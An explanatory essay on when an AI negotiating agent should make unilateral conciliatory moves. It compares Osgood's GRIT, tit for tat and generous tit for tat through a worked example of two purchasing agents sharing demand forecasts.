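# When an AI agent should make unilateral conciliatory moves toward an unaligned counterpart

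## What counts as a unilateral conciliatory move

A unilateral conciliatory move is an act that benefits or reassures the other side in a dispute, at some sacrifice or risk to the party making it, without a prior agreement that the other side will give anything in return. Psychologists and political scientists worked on the idea during the Cold War as they looked for a way to reverse the arms race. Firms and individuals can now have an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, negotiate for them, and whoever designs the agent has to decide how readily it should make such moves.

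Suppose a pump maker and a lift maker buy the same electric motor from the same supplier, each through an AI purchasing agent. The supplier would lower its price for a joint order, but the agents must first show each other their firms' demand forecasts and agree whose motors ship first. Neither will show its forecast, because the other could see when its firm most needs the motors and book the supplier's capacity before then. Both also claim first delivery. Two weeks later, they still have no joint order and both firms are paying full price. Either agent could try to break the deadlock by sending its forecast unasked or dropping its claim to go first, even though the other has promised nothing in return.

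An agent's principal is the firm it acts for, and the principal bears the loss if a friendly move goes wrong. A move's exposure is the most the principal could lose if the other side exploits the move, either by taking the benefit and giving nothing back or by demanding more. The two moves open to the pump maker's agent differ a good deal in exposure, because the agent can renew its claim to first delivery the next morning but cannot recall a forecast that the other side has read.

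### Concessions, messages, appeasement and surrender

The Cold War term for such a move was *unilateral initiative*. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a news report of a talk by the psychologist Charles Osgood to a student disarmament group, gives a working definition: an activity that is peaceful in itself and "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". Withdrawing some foreign bases was one example. The template matters because it shows the other side what a fitting response would be, as when sharing a forecast invites the other side to share one.

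In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz distinguished unilateral initiatives from unilateral disarmament, the rapid dismantling of a whole arsenal whatever the opponent does. An initiative is much smaller and must leave the opponent room to reciprocate. Horowitz counted it as genuine only if no demand for reciprocation came before or after it. That condition is probably too strict for commerce, because an agent that sends its forecast and then asks for its counterpart's has still moved first, and its principal still carries the risk.

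A unilateral conciliatory move has to put something at stake without waiting for the other side to agree. If the pump maker's agent offers first delivery on condition that the lift maker's forecast arrives by Friday, it is bargaining, and it gives up nothing until the other side accepts. A friendly message puts even less at stake, because any counterpart can write that it values the relationship, including one that plans to book the supplier's capacity that afternoon. This is why theorists who study reassurance tend to look at costly messages. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models groups that may be "normal" or "bad" and cannot be sure which kind they face. In this model, costly messages sent in advance can prevent unnecessary wars, but the same messages can entrench a stalemate once violence has begun. A conciliatory move does not have to be a costly signal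 in the full sense, which is an act that a party with worse intentions would not find worthwhile.

Appeasement is harder to separate from a conciliatory move. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, defines it as making unilateral concessions to a challenger, or a potential one, in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. (Other scholars use the word for almost any settlement of grievances by compromise, which makes it close to a synonym for negotiation.) On Treisman's definition, the pump maker's agent could drop its claim to first delivery as either appeasement or a conciliatory move, depending on its purpose. If the lift maker's agent has threatened to buy up the supplier's stock, the pump maker's agent drops the claim to avert that, which can make sense even if the pump maker thinks the other firm is beyond reform. If there was no threat, the agent is trying to start an exchange.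 The counterpart may not see the distinction, because a concession made the day after a threat looks like a response to it, whatever the agent intended.

Surrender has no stopping point, and a concession that appears to have none can be mistaken for it. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a finite concession needs "an obvious place to stop" if the other side is not to read it as capitulation. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can fall back to 50 and hold there. At 49, the other side will assume that more concessions will follow, though the difference in money is trivial. The purchasing agent is therefore safer dropping one whole, named demand than reducing several slightly.

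These distinctions do not guarantee that the counterpart will understand the move. In *A Willingness to Talk*, Mitchell (1990) drew on two episodes in relations between Britain and Argentina and warned that even a well-designed gesture can fail because its target may miss, misread or ignore it. The definition therefore has to depend on what the mover does and risks. The mover hopes for reciprocation, an answer of comparable value, but it is not part of the move.

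### What "unaligned" covers

An unaligned counterpart is a person or AI system, not necessarily hostile, that pursues goals other than those the agent serves. Schelling treated pure conflict, in which every gain for one side is a loss for the other, as a special case that hardly arises outside a war of extermination. He applied the theory of strategy to "partners who distrust or disagree with each other" as much as to enemies. The two purchasing agents fit that description, and their deadlock remains even if each serves its own firm perfectly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each AI agent with its own user does not prevent conflict between agents if the users' interests diverge.

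The word "unaligned" therefore covers counterparts that will treat the same forecast differently. An indifferent counterpart has no wish to help or harm the pump maker. It will use the forecast in whatever way suits the lift maker, and will reciprocate only if that suits the lift maker too. A suspicious one would gladly share but expects a trick. It is a conditional cooperator, meaning that it cooperates only if it expects the other party to. A predatory one looks for parties that yield and asks them for more. In a deadlock, all three look the same from outside because each is withholding a forecast.

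### One friendly move in three games

Game theory can express this difference in payoffs. Each agent either cooperates (sends its forecast) or defects (withholds it), and each outcome has a numerical payoff for each agent. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after two prisoners who must each decide whether to inform on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of the payoffs, from best to worst: defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. The customary values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

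With these numbers, defection is the better choice whatever the other side does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two agents that reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Taking turns exploiting each other would also be worse than cooperating, since the average of 5 and 0 is 2.5.

Swapping the 5 and the 3 produces a different game, the assurance game or stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each prefers the stag if the other will come too. Swapping the 1 and the 0 instead produces Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. The last two columns of the table show greed and fear, two measures that Clifton (2020) applies to such games in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Greed is what a player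 gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is what it gains by defecting against a defector.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Now let the pump maker's agent send its forecast first, in full view, with no further dealings to come.

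In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this move is a gift, because the lift maker's agent has the forecast and still earns more by withholding its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem to David Hume, who described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart and who could each use the other's help. The farmer who helps today has no reason to expect help tomorrow, so neither helps, and both lose their harvests.

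In the stag hunt, the same forecast gives enough assurance to cooperate. Greed is negative, so fear is the only obstacle, and once the lift maker's agent sees that the other side has cooperated, its best reply is to cooperate too. When the moves are simultaneous, how much assurance a hunter needs depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs in the table, hunting the stag is the better choice if the chance that the other hunter will come is above one in three. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, where a stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is a guaranteed 3, the chance must be above three in four.

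In Chicken, the conciliatory move is to yield. If the counterpart will not yield, a self-interested agent will, because yielding earns it 1 and crashing earns it 0. But yielding also gives the counterpart 5, so a counterpart that foresees this has a strong reason to commit to not yielding. Clifton recalls the driver who conspicuously throws the steering wheel out of the car, and worries that AI agents could race one another to make such commitments. If neither side commits and both randomize according to the mixed-strategy equilibrium, then with these payoffs each yields only one time in three, and they crash in four cases out of nine.

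An agent seldom knows which game it is in, because it does not see the other side's payoffs, and the two sides may face different games. Suppose the pump maker is tempted to exploit cooperation (the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma), while the lift maker prefers to match it (those of the stag hunt). If they must choose at the same moment, both defect, because the lift maker can predict that the pump maker will. If the pump maker can move first and visibly, it does best to cooperate, because it will get 3 for openness and 1 for secrecy. If the lift maker instead moves first and shares its forecast, it gets nothing in return. The first mover's best choice therefore depends mostly on the counterpart's payoffs.

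### One move and a standing disposition

Firms usually buy motors more than once, and repetition changes the incentives in the Prisoner's Dilemma if nobody knows when it will end. If both agents know that the tenth order is the last, each will defect on it. Neither then has any future goodwill to protect on the ninth, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, thought it more realistic to assume that the number of meetings is not known in advance and that there is a fixed probability that the same two parties will meet again. They write this continuation probability as *w*.

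Suppose the lift maker's agent withholds its forecast today but would reciprocate openness from the next order onward. By moving first, the pump maker loses 1 point now (0 instead of 1) and gains 2 points (3 instead of 1) on every later order. If *w* is 0.9, there will be nine later orders on average, so the agent risks 1 point for an expected gain of 18. If *w* is 0.1, the average is about a ninth of an order, and the move loses points on average even though the counterpart is certain to reciprocate. If the counterpart never reciprocates, the agent loses only 1 point, provided it stops after one try.

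Whether an agent stops making conciliatory moves depends on its disposition, its standing tendency to act in a certain way across many encounters. A human buyer can decide each case afresh. A developer who builds an AI agent is choosing something closer to a policy, and the same software may run in many copies at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing work by the philosopher Peter Danielson, treats the players as programs that must do well against many kinds of opponent. A program that always cooperates fares badly there, because others can recognise and exploit it. A single generous act may therefore do an agent little harm even when a disposition to repeat it would be ruinous.

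Developers already write such dispositions down. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, covers cases where Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent that represents another. It says Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. Claude should also be courteous to other AI agents if they keep up basic courtesy, and may treat them with suspicion if they turn adversarial. This disposition is conditional, but it concerns manners and honesty more than concessions, and it leaves open whether Claude should send the forecast.

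There are three positions on when to make conciliatory moves. The first is Osgood's strategy of graduated and reciprocated initiatives (GRIT), in which one side begins. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* describes each unilateral step in GRIT as small and reversible enough not to endanger the mover's security. The second is to reciprocate, using a rule such as tit for tat, which cooperates at the start and then copies the other side's last move. The third is to hold firm, as Pericles urged the Athenians to do in a speech Treisman quotes, because giving in to Sparta would lead to "some greater demand".

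The camps give different advice for the pump maker's deadlock. Osgood would send something small today, perhaps one month of the forecast. Two agents that strictly copy each other will keep withholding, because each last saw the other withhold. An agent that holds firm waits for the lift maker to give way. Much of the disagreement is about whether a counterpart will see an unearned concession as a sign of goodwill or weakness. The camps also disagree about how long to keep making concessions when no answer comes, and how much weight to give to onlookers, such as the next firm that has to share a supplier with the pump maker and has heard how the pump maker's agent behaved.

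## The case for moving first in small announced steps

Osgood's case for moving first begins with the claim that small unilateral steps create an arms race and so can also undo it. He published the argument in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and revised it over the next two decades. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), he set out the psychology behind the strategy and ten rules for applying it.

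### An arms race in reverse

People find it easier to think about things that fit together, a habit Osgood called psycho-logic. If we believe we are kind and fair, we conclude that our opponents must be cruel and unfair. We then judge the same act differently depending on who does it, so sending combat troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border seems acceptable when we do it and dastardly when they do. Each side therefore sees its own weapons as defence and the other side's as preparation for attack. It responds with more weapons, which confirm the other side's fears.

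Fear also makes the pattern harder to escape. Osgood argued that people under too much stress fall back on their most habitual responses, so they are less likely to find a new solution when they need one most. He added that immediate, concrete rewards outweigh remote ones, so a profitable arms contract today has more influence than the possibility of a nuclear war.

In his 1961 talk to students, which The Harvard Crimson reported, Osgood agreed that disarmament negotiations seemed futile in such an atmosphere. But he found hope in how quickly each side copied the other's hostile moves, because they might copy friendly ones too. He gave a recent example in which the Soviet Union made a gesture of goodwill over an American RB-47 spy plane and President Kennedy then repeated that U-2 spy flights had stopped. He said the "editorial images" of both countries had changed markedly. This is weak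 evidence for a disarmament strategy, since a government can welcome a gesture without giving up any weapons.

Osgood compared his strategy, GRIT, with deliberate escalation. An escalating government acts without waiting for agreement, pushes its opponent to respond, and gradually raises the stakes until one side gives way or both are destroyed. GRIT also starts unilaterally, presses the opponent to respond, and proceeds gradually, but each step is meant to lower tension. The political scientist Mulford Sibley, whom Horowitz quotes, similarly observed that the arms race had come from a long series of unilateral acts, not from any international agreement.

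The strategy still has advocates. In *Escalation or Reconciliation* (Peace Magazine, 2022), Marc Pilisuk contrasts it with Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, whose 44 rungs run from critical diplomatic notices to nuclear attacks on cities. Pilisuk suggests small conciliatory moves over the war in Ukraine, such as allowing civilians safe passage and gradually relaxing sanctions.

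### The ten rules

Osgood's first four rules protect the side that moves. A step must not reduce that side's capacity to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation. Osgood regarded the arsenal as a "security base" that made it possible to take limited risks, provided the arsenal was plainly for retaliation and no larger than deterrence required. A step also must not cripple the capacity to meet a conventional attack with a graded conventional response, so he would start in the regions with the least tension and only later extend the steps to the most dangerous ones.

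The risk of each step should depend on how the other side responded to earlier ones. If its response is genuine and proportionate, the next step can be riskier. If not, the next step should carry about the same risk as the last. Steps should also vary in kind and place so that the mover doesn't become too weak in any one area, such as nuclear submarines or Europe. Variety also gives the opponent more ways to respond, whereas steady pressure in one area can feel like a threat.

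Three more rules are meant to draw a response. The mover must make its peaceful intent clear and keep threats out of the campaign, because Osgood thought that threats and promises produce incompatible reactions and destroy each other's credibility. The mover should also announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy, because even a friendly surprise can be destabilising and the announcement shapes how the opponent interprets the act. The opening step must not be large or sudden. Osgood accepted that an opponent could read such a step as a loss of confidence and become more aggressive. Advocates of holding firm see much the same danger in concessions generally.

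The announcement should invite a conciliatory move in return but leave its form and size open. A precise request sounds like a demand, and a demand implies a penalty for refusal. Osgood also believed that nothing softens an opponent as much as "his own, voluntary act of reciprocating".

The last three rules are about proving good faith. The mover must carry out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything. It can accept the risk because it should have assessed it before the announcement. It must also keep going for "a considerable period", even with no response. Osgood compared this to steadily pounding a nail, and admitted that it "raises the hackles of most military men". Finally, steps should be unambiguous and easy to verify, because suspicious governments misread deeds as well as words. In his 1961 talk, for example, he proposed an early warning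 system that worked in both directions, which would show that its owner did not intend to strike first.

The ten rules require the mover to keep its means of answering an attack in proportion, but none of them specifies when to answer one.

The list changed over the years. An article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes several rules from the 1962 book. One of them, missing from the 1983 list, required that the opponent be unable to predict the field, place or time of a step until it was announced. The 1962 rule on persistence was stronger than the 1983 version. It required the mover to continue regardless of "events of a tension-increasing nature elsewhere", while the 1983 version covers only a lack of reciprocation. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that a ten-rule version from 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the mover if the other side defects.

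### A worked sequence for two purchasing agents

*ALSO* (2026), a paper on how AI agents can choose strategies in social situations, includes GRIT among its example instructions for language models. Under this instruction, an agent in a deadlock announces and takes a small conciliatory step, then invites the other side to reciprocate without demanding it. The paper lists tit for tat as a separate instruction. To follow the GRIT instruction, the pump maker's agent would still need to know how small a step should be and when to stop.

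Suppose a joint order would save the pump maker $40,000 a year. If the pump maker sent the lift maker its forecast for the whole year, it could lose up to $30,000, because the lift maker could book the supplier's capacity for every busy week. The pump maker therefore allows its agent to risk $1,000 on any one step and $3,000 in all. It also keeps its own account with the supplier as a security base, so it can still buy motors alone at full price.

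On Monday, the agent tells the lift maker's agent that it plans a series of small steps to get the joint order moving. It says that on Wednesday it will send its forecast for February, a quiet month, and that it would welcome any step in return. It sends the forecast as announced, risking $500, and gets nothing back.

The following week, the pump maker's agent tries a step of the same size in a different area. It announces that it will pay $500 for an independent test of the motor, then does so and shares the results. This time the lift maker's agent sends one month of its own forecast. The pump maker's agent didn't specifically ask for the forecast, but it is a fair response, so the next step can be larger.

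In the third week, the agent announces and sends its forecasts for April and May, which puts $1,000 at risk. The lift maker's agent finds the pump maker's busiest week in May and books the supplier's capacity for that week. The pump maker has to spend an extra $900 to get its motors elsewhere.

The agent now responds in the field where the lift maker took advantage. It says what it has seen, uses the pump maker's own account to book the other busy weeks in April and May, and says it will send no more forecasts until the lift maker releases the week it took. It books only capacity that the pump maker can use, and it stays in the joint order. A week later, it announces another $500 step in a different field, such as paying for a survey of freight prices that both firms can use. Osgood's 1962 wording supports treating the two fields separately, since he wanted initiatives to continue despite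 hostile events elsewhere.

If the survey brings no response, the agent can take one more $500 step before it reaches its limit. Osgood gave no such limit. The total risk grows with each unanswered step, even if the risk per step stays the same. Sixty unanswered steps of $500 would put as much at risk as sending the whole forecast on the first day, and an agent that can take a step every minute could take that many in an hour.

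The sequence also shows why the agent should announce only one specific step at a time. If it had promised its June forecast before the lift maker booked the week in May, it would have had to break its word or expose its principal again.

Osgood defended GRIT by arguing that its risk "comes in small packages". If failure costs everything at risk and success brings the full saving, a campaign that risks at most $3,000 is worth trying when its chance of success is above about 7 per cent. Sending the whole forecast at once would need a chance above 43 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates GRIT's advantage, because a small step may be less convincing than a large one.

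Small steps have another weakness. The international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler, in a passage that Bidgood quotes, points out that nothing in GRIT guarantees that a party that has kept faith over small matters will do so over larger ones, and that the temptation to cheat grows with each round. The lift maker's agent may have sent one month of its forecast only to obtain two months of the pump maker's. The best protection is probably to increase the steps so slowly that a counterpart always loses more by ending the exchange than it gains by exploiting the latest step. Osgood's rules allow for this, but they include no test for whether the increase is slow enough.

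### How GRIT differs from tit for tat and unconditional kindness

Tit for tat usually has two moves, cooperate and defect. Ignoring a forecast and using it to book the supplier's capacity both count as defection, so they get the same response. Under GRIT, silence is a reason to try again, while exploitation is a reason to defend.

| The other side's last act | GRIT | Tit for tat | Unconditional kindness |
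|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a friendly move | Take a somewhat larger step | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Gave nothing back | Take another step of about the same size | Defect | Cooperate |
| Exploited a friendly move | Respond in proportion, and continue small steps elsewhere | Defect | Cooperate |

An agent using GRIT is therefore more patient than one playing tit for tat, but it risks less on each move while trust is low. GRIT also depends on explanation. Osgood wanted the opponent to know that each step belonged to a plan, whereas an agent playing tit for tat never has to describe its rule. In the passage that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, the 1962 book calls GRIT "more like courtship than marriage", with each side watching the other and leading or following in turn.

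GRIT adjusts to the other side's conduct and keeps something back for defence, while unconditional kindness does neither. The two are most alike when a counterpart stays silent, because Osgood's rule on persistence then produces one small gift after another. A predatory counterpart that understands the rule could keep accepting the gifts, and only a limit on time or on the total given would stop it. Psychologists later compared GRIT with tit for tat in laboratory games.

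### Why the other side would respond

Horowitz subtitled his 1965 paper *A Strategy in Search of a Theory*. He thought it would be premature to abandon unilateral initiatives, but he did not think their advocates had explained why an opponent would reciprocate. He counted Osgood, Sibley, Erich Fromm and Bertrand Russell among those advocates.

According to Horowitz, advocates of small, announced first moves assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union were becoming more alike, so Moscow would be willing to follow Washington's example. He thought that peaceful coexistence was just as likely to intensify the rivalry. He also doubted that leaders were free to respond, because competition with the enemy had become useful in the domestic politics of the United States and probably of the Soviet Union, and workers in arms factories depended on it for their jobs. He argued that officials under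 stress behave irrationally, especially when they gain so little from behaving rationally, and that the strategy seemed to require altruism to be as strong a motive as self-interest.

The charge of altruism does not fit Osgood well, because his plan kept the nuclear deterrent and he expected world opinion to put pressure on an opponent that refused to reciprocate. He agreed with Horowitz that officials think poorly under stress, which was part of his own diagnosis. He argued that a series of small, verifiable steps would gradually make them less suspicious.

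This answer is somewhat circular, because the early steps have to work on people who are still too suspicious to interpret them fairly. Osgood himself recalled that many Americans in the 1960s could not believe that the Soviet Union and China had become enemies, and thought it "must be a Communist trick". People that suspicious can also dismiss a small concession as a trick, although repetition and verification make this harder.

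Horowitz's point about domestic interests is harder to answer. A government can understand a peaceful gesture and still gain more at home from continuing the rivalry. Similarly, the lift maker's agent might recognise the forecast as goodwill but have orders never to share data. Osgood would accept any form of reciprocation, so the agent could drop its claim to first delivery instead, but this does not help if the lift maker prefers the deadlock.

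Osgood's psychological reasons for expecting a response may also be weaker when both negotiators are AI agents. Their exchange may be private, which removes the pressure of outside opinion, and a program may not have anxieties that a friendly act can calm. But a suspicious counterpart that wants to cooperate still has an incentive to respond once it has evidence that doing so is safe. A purely self-interested one does too, if it expects larger benefits later and knows that exploitation would end them. GRIT gives a predatory counterpart no reason to respond unless it values future cooperation more than what it can take now.

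Osgood hoped that unilateral steps would give negotiations the momentum they lacked, but Horowitz thought such steps were more feasible once the two sides were already negotiating, and that agreements between them might make unilateral steps possible later. If the two purchasing agents can agree on something minor, such as a common format for forecasts, they may do well to start there, as Horowitz would advise. Otherwise, one of them has to move first, or both will keep paying full price.

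## The case for returning what the other side does

An agent that follows tit for tat makes only one concession to a counterpart that never reciprocates, whereas Osgood's rules could lead it to make a series of them. Under tit for tat, the pump maker's agent would send its forecast with the first order. If the lift maker's agent sent no forecast in return, the pump maker's agent would withhold its own on every later order until the lift maker's agent sent something.

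### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat owes much of its reputation to two computer tournaments, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). For the first, he invited game theorists to write programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fourteen entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Axelrod ran the contest five times to make the scores more stable.

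Tit for tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest entry and won. It averaged 504 points a game, where constant mutual cooperation scores 600 and constant mutual defection scores 200. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last couple of rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs did well mainly because they scored about 600 points with one another.

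The order of the nice programs within the top eight depended on how well they scored against the other entries. One of these, Downing, estimated how its opponent responded to each kind of move and then chose whatever it expected to score best. It initially assumed that opponents would not respond at all, so it defected on its first two moves and provoked retaliation. Tit for tat's replies were regular enough for Downing to learn that cooperating scored better, but most of the nice programs fell into low-scoring exchanges with it. Axelrod found that Downing would have won by a large margin if it had initially assumed that its opponents were responsive.

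Another entry, Joss, played tit for tat but defected 10 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated. Against tit for tat, its first such defection came on the sixth move and set off a chain of alternating retaliation. A second, on move 25, left both programs defecting for the rest of the game. Joss won the match by 241 points to 236, but both scores were poor.

The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries. The entrants had all read Axelrod's analysis of the first, and they did not know how long each game would last. Rapoport sent in tit for tat again, and it won again.

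Many entrants had learned from the first round that forgiving programs score well. Axelrod had pointed out that tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won that round if anyone had submitted it. Other entrants wrote programs to exploit such leniency. One of these programs, Tester, defected on the first move to test its opponent. If the opponent retaliated, Tester cooperated and then played tit for tat. Otherwise it soon settled into defecting every other move, which tit for two tats never punished. Tit for two tats came 24th, but Tester came only 46th, because its test defections lost it many points against opponents that retaliated sooner.

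Axelrod also simulated a long series of future tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. Tit for tat led throughout. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that ever defected first, gained ground for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs. As they disappeared, it lost its source of points and was extinct by the thousandth generation.

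Axelrod attributed the rule's success to a combination of qualities. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first. It retaliates at once, so the other side gains nothing by exploiting it, and it forgives as soon as the other side cooperates again. It is also clear enough for an opponent to work out that cooperation is the best reply. Axelrod began the project believing that one should be slow to anger, but he changed his mind after seeing the results, because an unanswered defection suggests to the other side that it can gain by defecting. He therefore disagreed directly with Osgood, who wanted the mover to persist through a long silence.

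He also advised players not to envy the other side's success. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a single game, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won both tournaments by drawing cooperation out of many different opponents. A pump maker should therefore judge its agent by how much the company saves over all its dealings, not by whether the agent did better than the lift maker.

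### How long the relationship has to last

Tit for tat can hold a self-interested counterpart to cooperation only if the two are likely enough to meet again. Suppose the lift maker's agent knows that it faces tit for tat and that the continuation probability is *w*. It can expect the following totals:

- Always cooperate: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
- Always defect: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)
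- Alternate, defecting first: 5 + 0 + 5*w*² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − *w*²)

Against tit for tat, constant cooperation does at least as well as constant defection when *w* is 1/2 or more. It does at least as well as alternating between defection and cooperation when 3(1 + *w*) is at least 5, so *w* must be 2/3 or more. Alternating is harder to deter because the defector accepts one round of punishment, after which tit for tat cooperates again. Axelrod showed that if neither of these strategies can beat constant cooperation, no other strategy can, because tit for tat remembers only one move.

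A continuation probability of 2/3 means two more orders on average after the current one. If the lift maker expects fewer, it gains by defecting even against a counterpart that is certain to retaliate. Axelrod gives the example of a manufacturer close to bankruptcy, whose best customers suddenly find faults in the goods and refuse to pay. The lift maker's view of the future therefore matters as much as the pump maker's, and a rumour that the pump maker is about to change suppliers could end cooperation before any order has gone wrong.

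Axelrod suggested making future dealings matter more by meeting more often or splitting a large deal into stages. *Evolutionary games on graphs* similarly recommends dividing a single Prisoner's Dilemma into many small ones with an uncertain end. For instance, two purchasing agents could swap forecasts a month at a time. Small steps discourage cheating because cheating on any one exchange is worth less than the later exchanges it would forfeit. Osgood also wanted small steps, but to limit the mover's risk and calm the opponent.

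### What one mistake does

The calculation assumes that both sides do what they intend and see what the other has done. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) describes two ways this can fail. A player may defect by accident or misremember what happened. For example, one purchasing agent could send another a forecast in a file that the recipient cannot open, and the recipient would record that its counterpart had withheld the forecast.

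Suppose both agents play tit for tat and have cooperated for months. Then a fault stops the lift maker's agent from sending its forecast. On the next order, the pump maker's agent withholds its own forecast in return, while the lift maker's agent sends one because the pump maker's agent did so last time. On the order after that, they swap roles. Each agent now alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 a round instead of 3, and the pattern continues until something else disrupts it.

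A second mistake may restore cooperation, but it may just as easily turn the alternation into constant mutual defection. If errors are rare and the game is very long, the agents spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter both defecting, so they average 2.25 points a round. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two agents that tossed coins would do equally well. Making errors rarer does not change this average, because each spell of cooperation, alternation or defection lasts longer.

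Tit for tat can nevertheless be the best of several flawed strategies. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance of players misperceiving each choice, and tit for tat still came first, since many of its rivals forgave even less. He recognised its weakness, however, and thought a better rule might return "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". His military example was a proposal for the United States to move one division to Europe for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised there. The response would be automatic but smaller than the provocation, so each round of retaliation would be weaker than the last.

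### How much to forgive

The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund defined forgiveness mathematically in 1992. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) sets out the notation researchers now use. Each player has two probabilities of cooperating. The first applies after its opponent has cooperated and measures reciprocity, and the second applies after its opponent has defected and measures forgiveness. Tit for tat is (1, 0) and unconditional cooperation is (1, 1). Generous tit for tat always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with a fixed probability between 0 and 1.

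Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which players make errors and successful strategies spread. Tit for tat helped cooperation to gain a foothold, but generous tit for tat eventually displaced it. Its forgiveness rate depends on the payoffs. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting alone (5), *R* for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *S* for cooperating alone (0). The rate is then

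min[1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)] = min[1/3, 1/2] = 1/3.

Each term in the brackets blocks one way of taking advantage. Suppose the pump maker's agent forgives with probability *q* and the lift maker's agent alternates between defecting and cooperating. When the lift maker's agent defects, it earns 5, because the pump maker's agent is returning its earlier cooperation. When it then cooperates, it earns 3 if the pump maker's agent forgives it and 0 if not. Its average is (5 + 3*q*)/2, which exceeds 3 when *q* is above 1/3. If it always defects, it earns 5 when forgiven and 1 when not, an average of 1 + 4*q*, which exceeds 3 only when *q* is above 1/2. The table gives the lift maker's average payoff per round in a long game.

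| Pump maker's forgiveness rate | Lift maker always cooperates | Lift maker alternates | Lift maker always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1/3 (generous tit for tat) | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 1 (unconditional cooperation) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An agent can therefore forgive at most one third of defections before a calculating counterpart gains by defecting. At exactly that rate, alternating between defection and cooperation scores as well as steady cooperation, so a cautious designer would set the rate slightly lower. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, call a strategy a "partner" if it is never the first to defect and steady cooperation is a best reply to it. Generous tit for tat meets both conditions, even against an opponent that remembers far more of the game than it does.

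With this much forgiveness, a mistake does limited harm. Each side forgives a defection with probability one-third, so a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes.

The formula assumes a game with no end. If the game continues after each round with probability *w*, the limit on generosity with these payoffs falls to 1 − 2/(3*w*). The limit is about 26 per cent when *w* is 0.9 and zero when *w* is 2/3, the point at which even strict tit for tat only just deters a counterpart from defecting. An agent that expects few further dealings therefore can't be generous without giving its counterpart a reason to defect.

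An agent can be more generous when it gives up little by cooperating. If one side gives up *c* to provide the other with a benefit *b*, the limit on how often it can forgive in a long game is 1 − *c*/*b*. An agent that gives up a fifth of what the recipient gains can forgive four times out of five, but one that gives up 95 per cent can forgive only one time in twenty. This fits the simulations in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, where generous strategies were abundant when players gave up little by cooperating.

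Copying the other side's moves can also fail to encourage cooperation if the copying is too unreliable. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman considered a player that copies its opponent's last move only some of the time and otherwise does the opposite. With the payoffs they chose, the opponent does best to always cooperate if the player copies more than 11 times out of 16, and to always defect if it copies less often. Near that threshold, a small drop in reliability can therefore lose the player all of its opponent's cooperation.

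The guarantee also deters only a counterpart that weighs its options. It does not stop one that defects even when it gains nothing by doing so. Against constant defection, generous tit for tat averages 2/3 of a point per round, whereas tit for tat loses one point at the start and then earns 1 each round.

### Two reciprocators who begin by withholding

Tit for tat's opening cooperation doesn't help the two purchasing agents, because they have already been deadlocked for two weeks. If both now apply the rule to that history, they will stay deadlocked permanently and earn 1 a round instead of a possible 3, even if each would gladly answer a forecast with one of its own.

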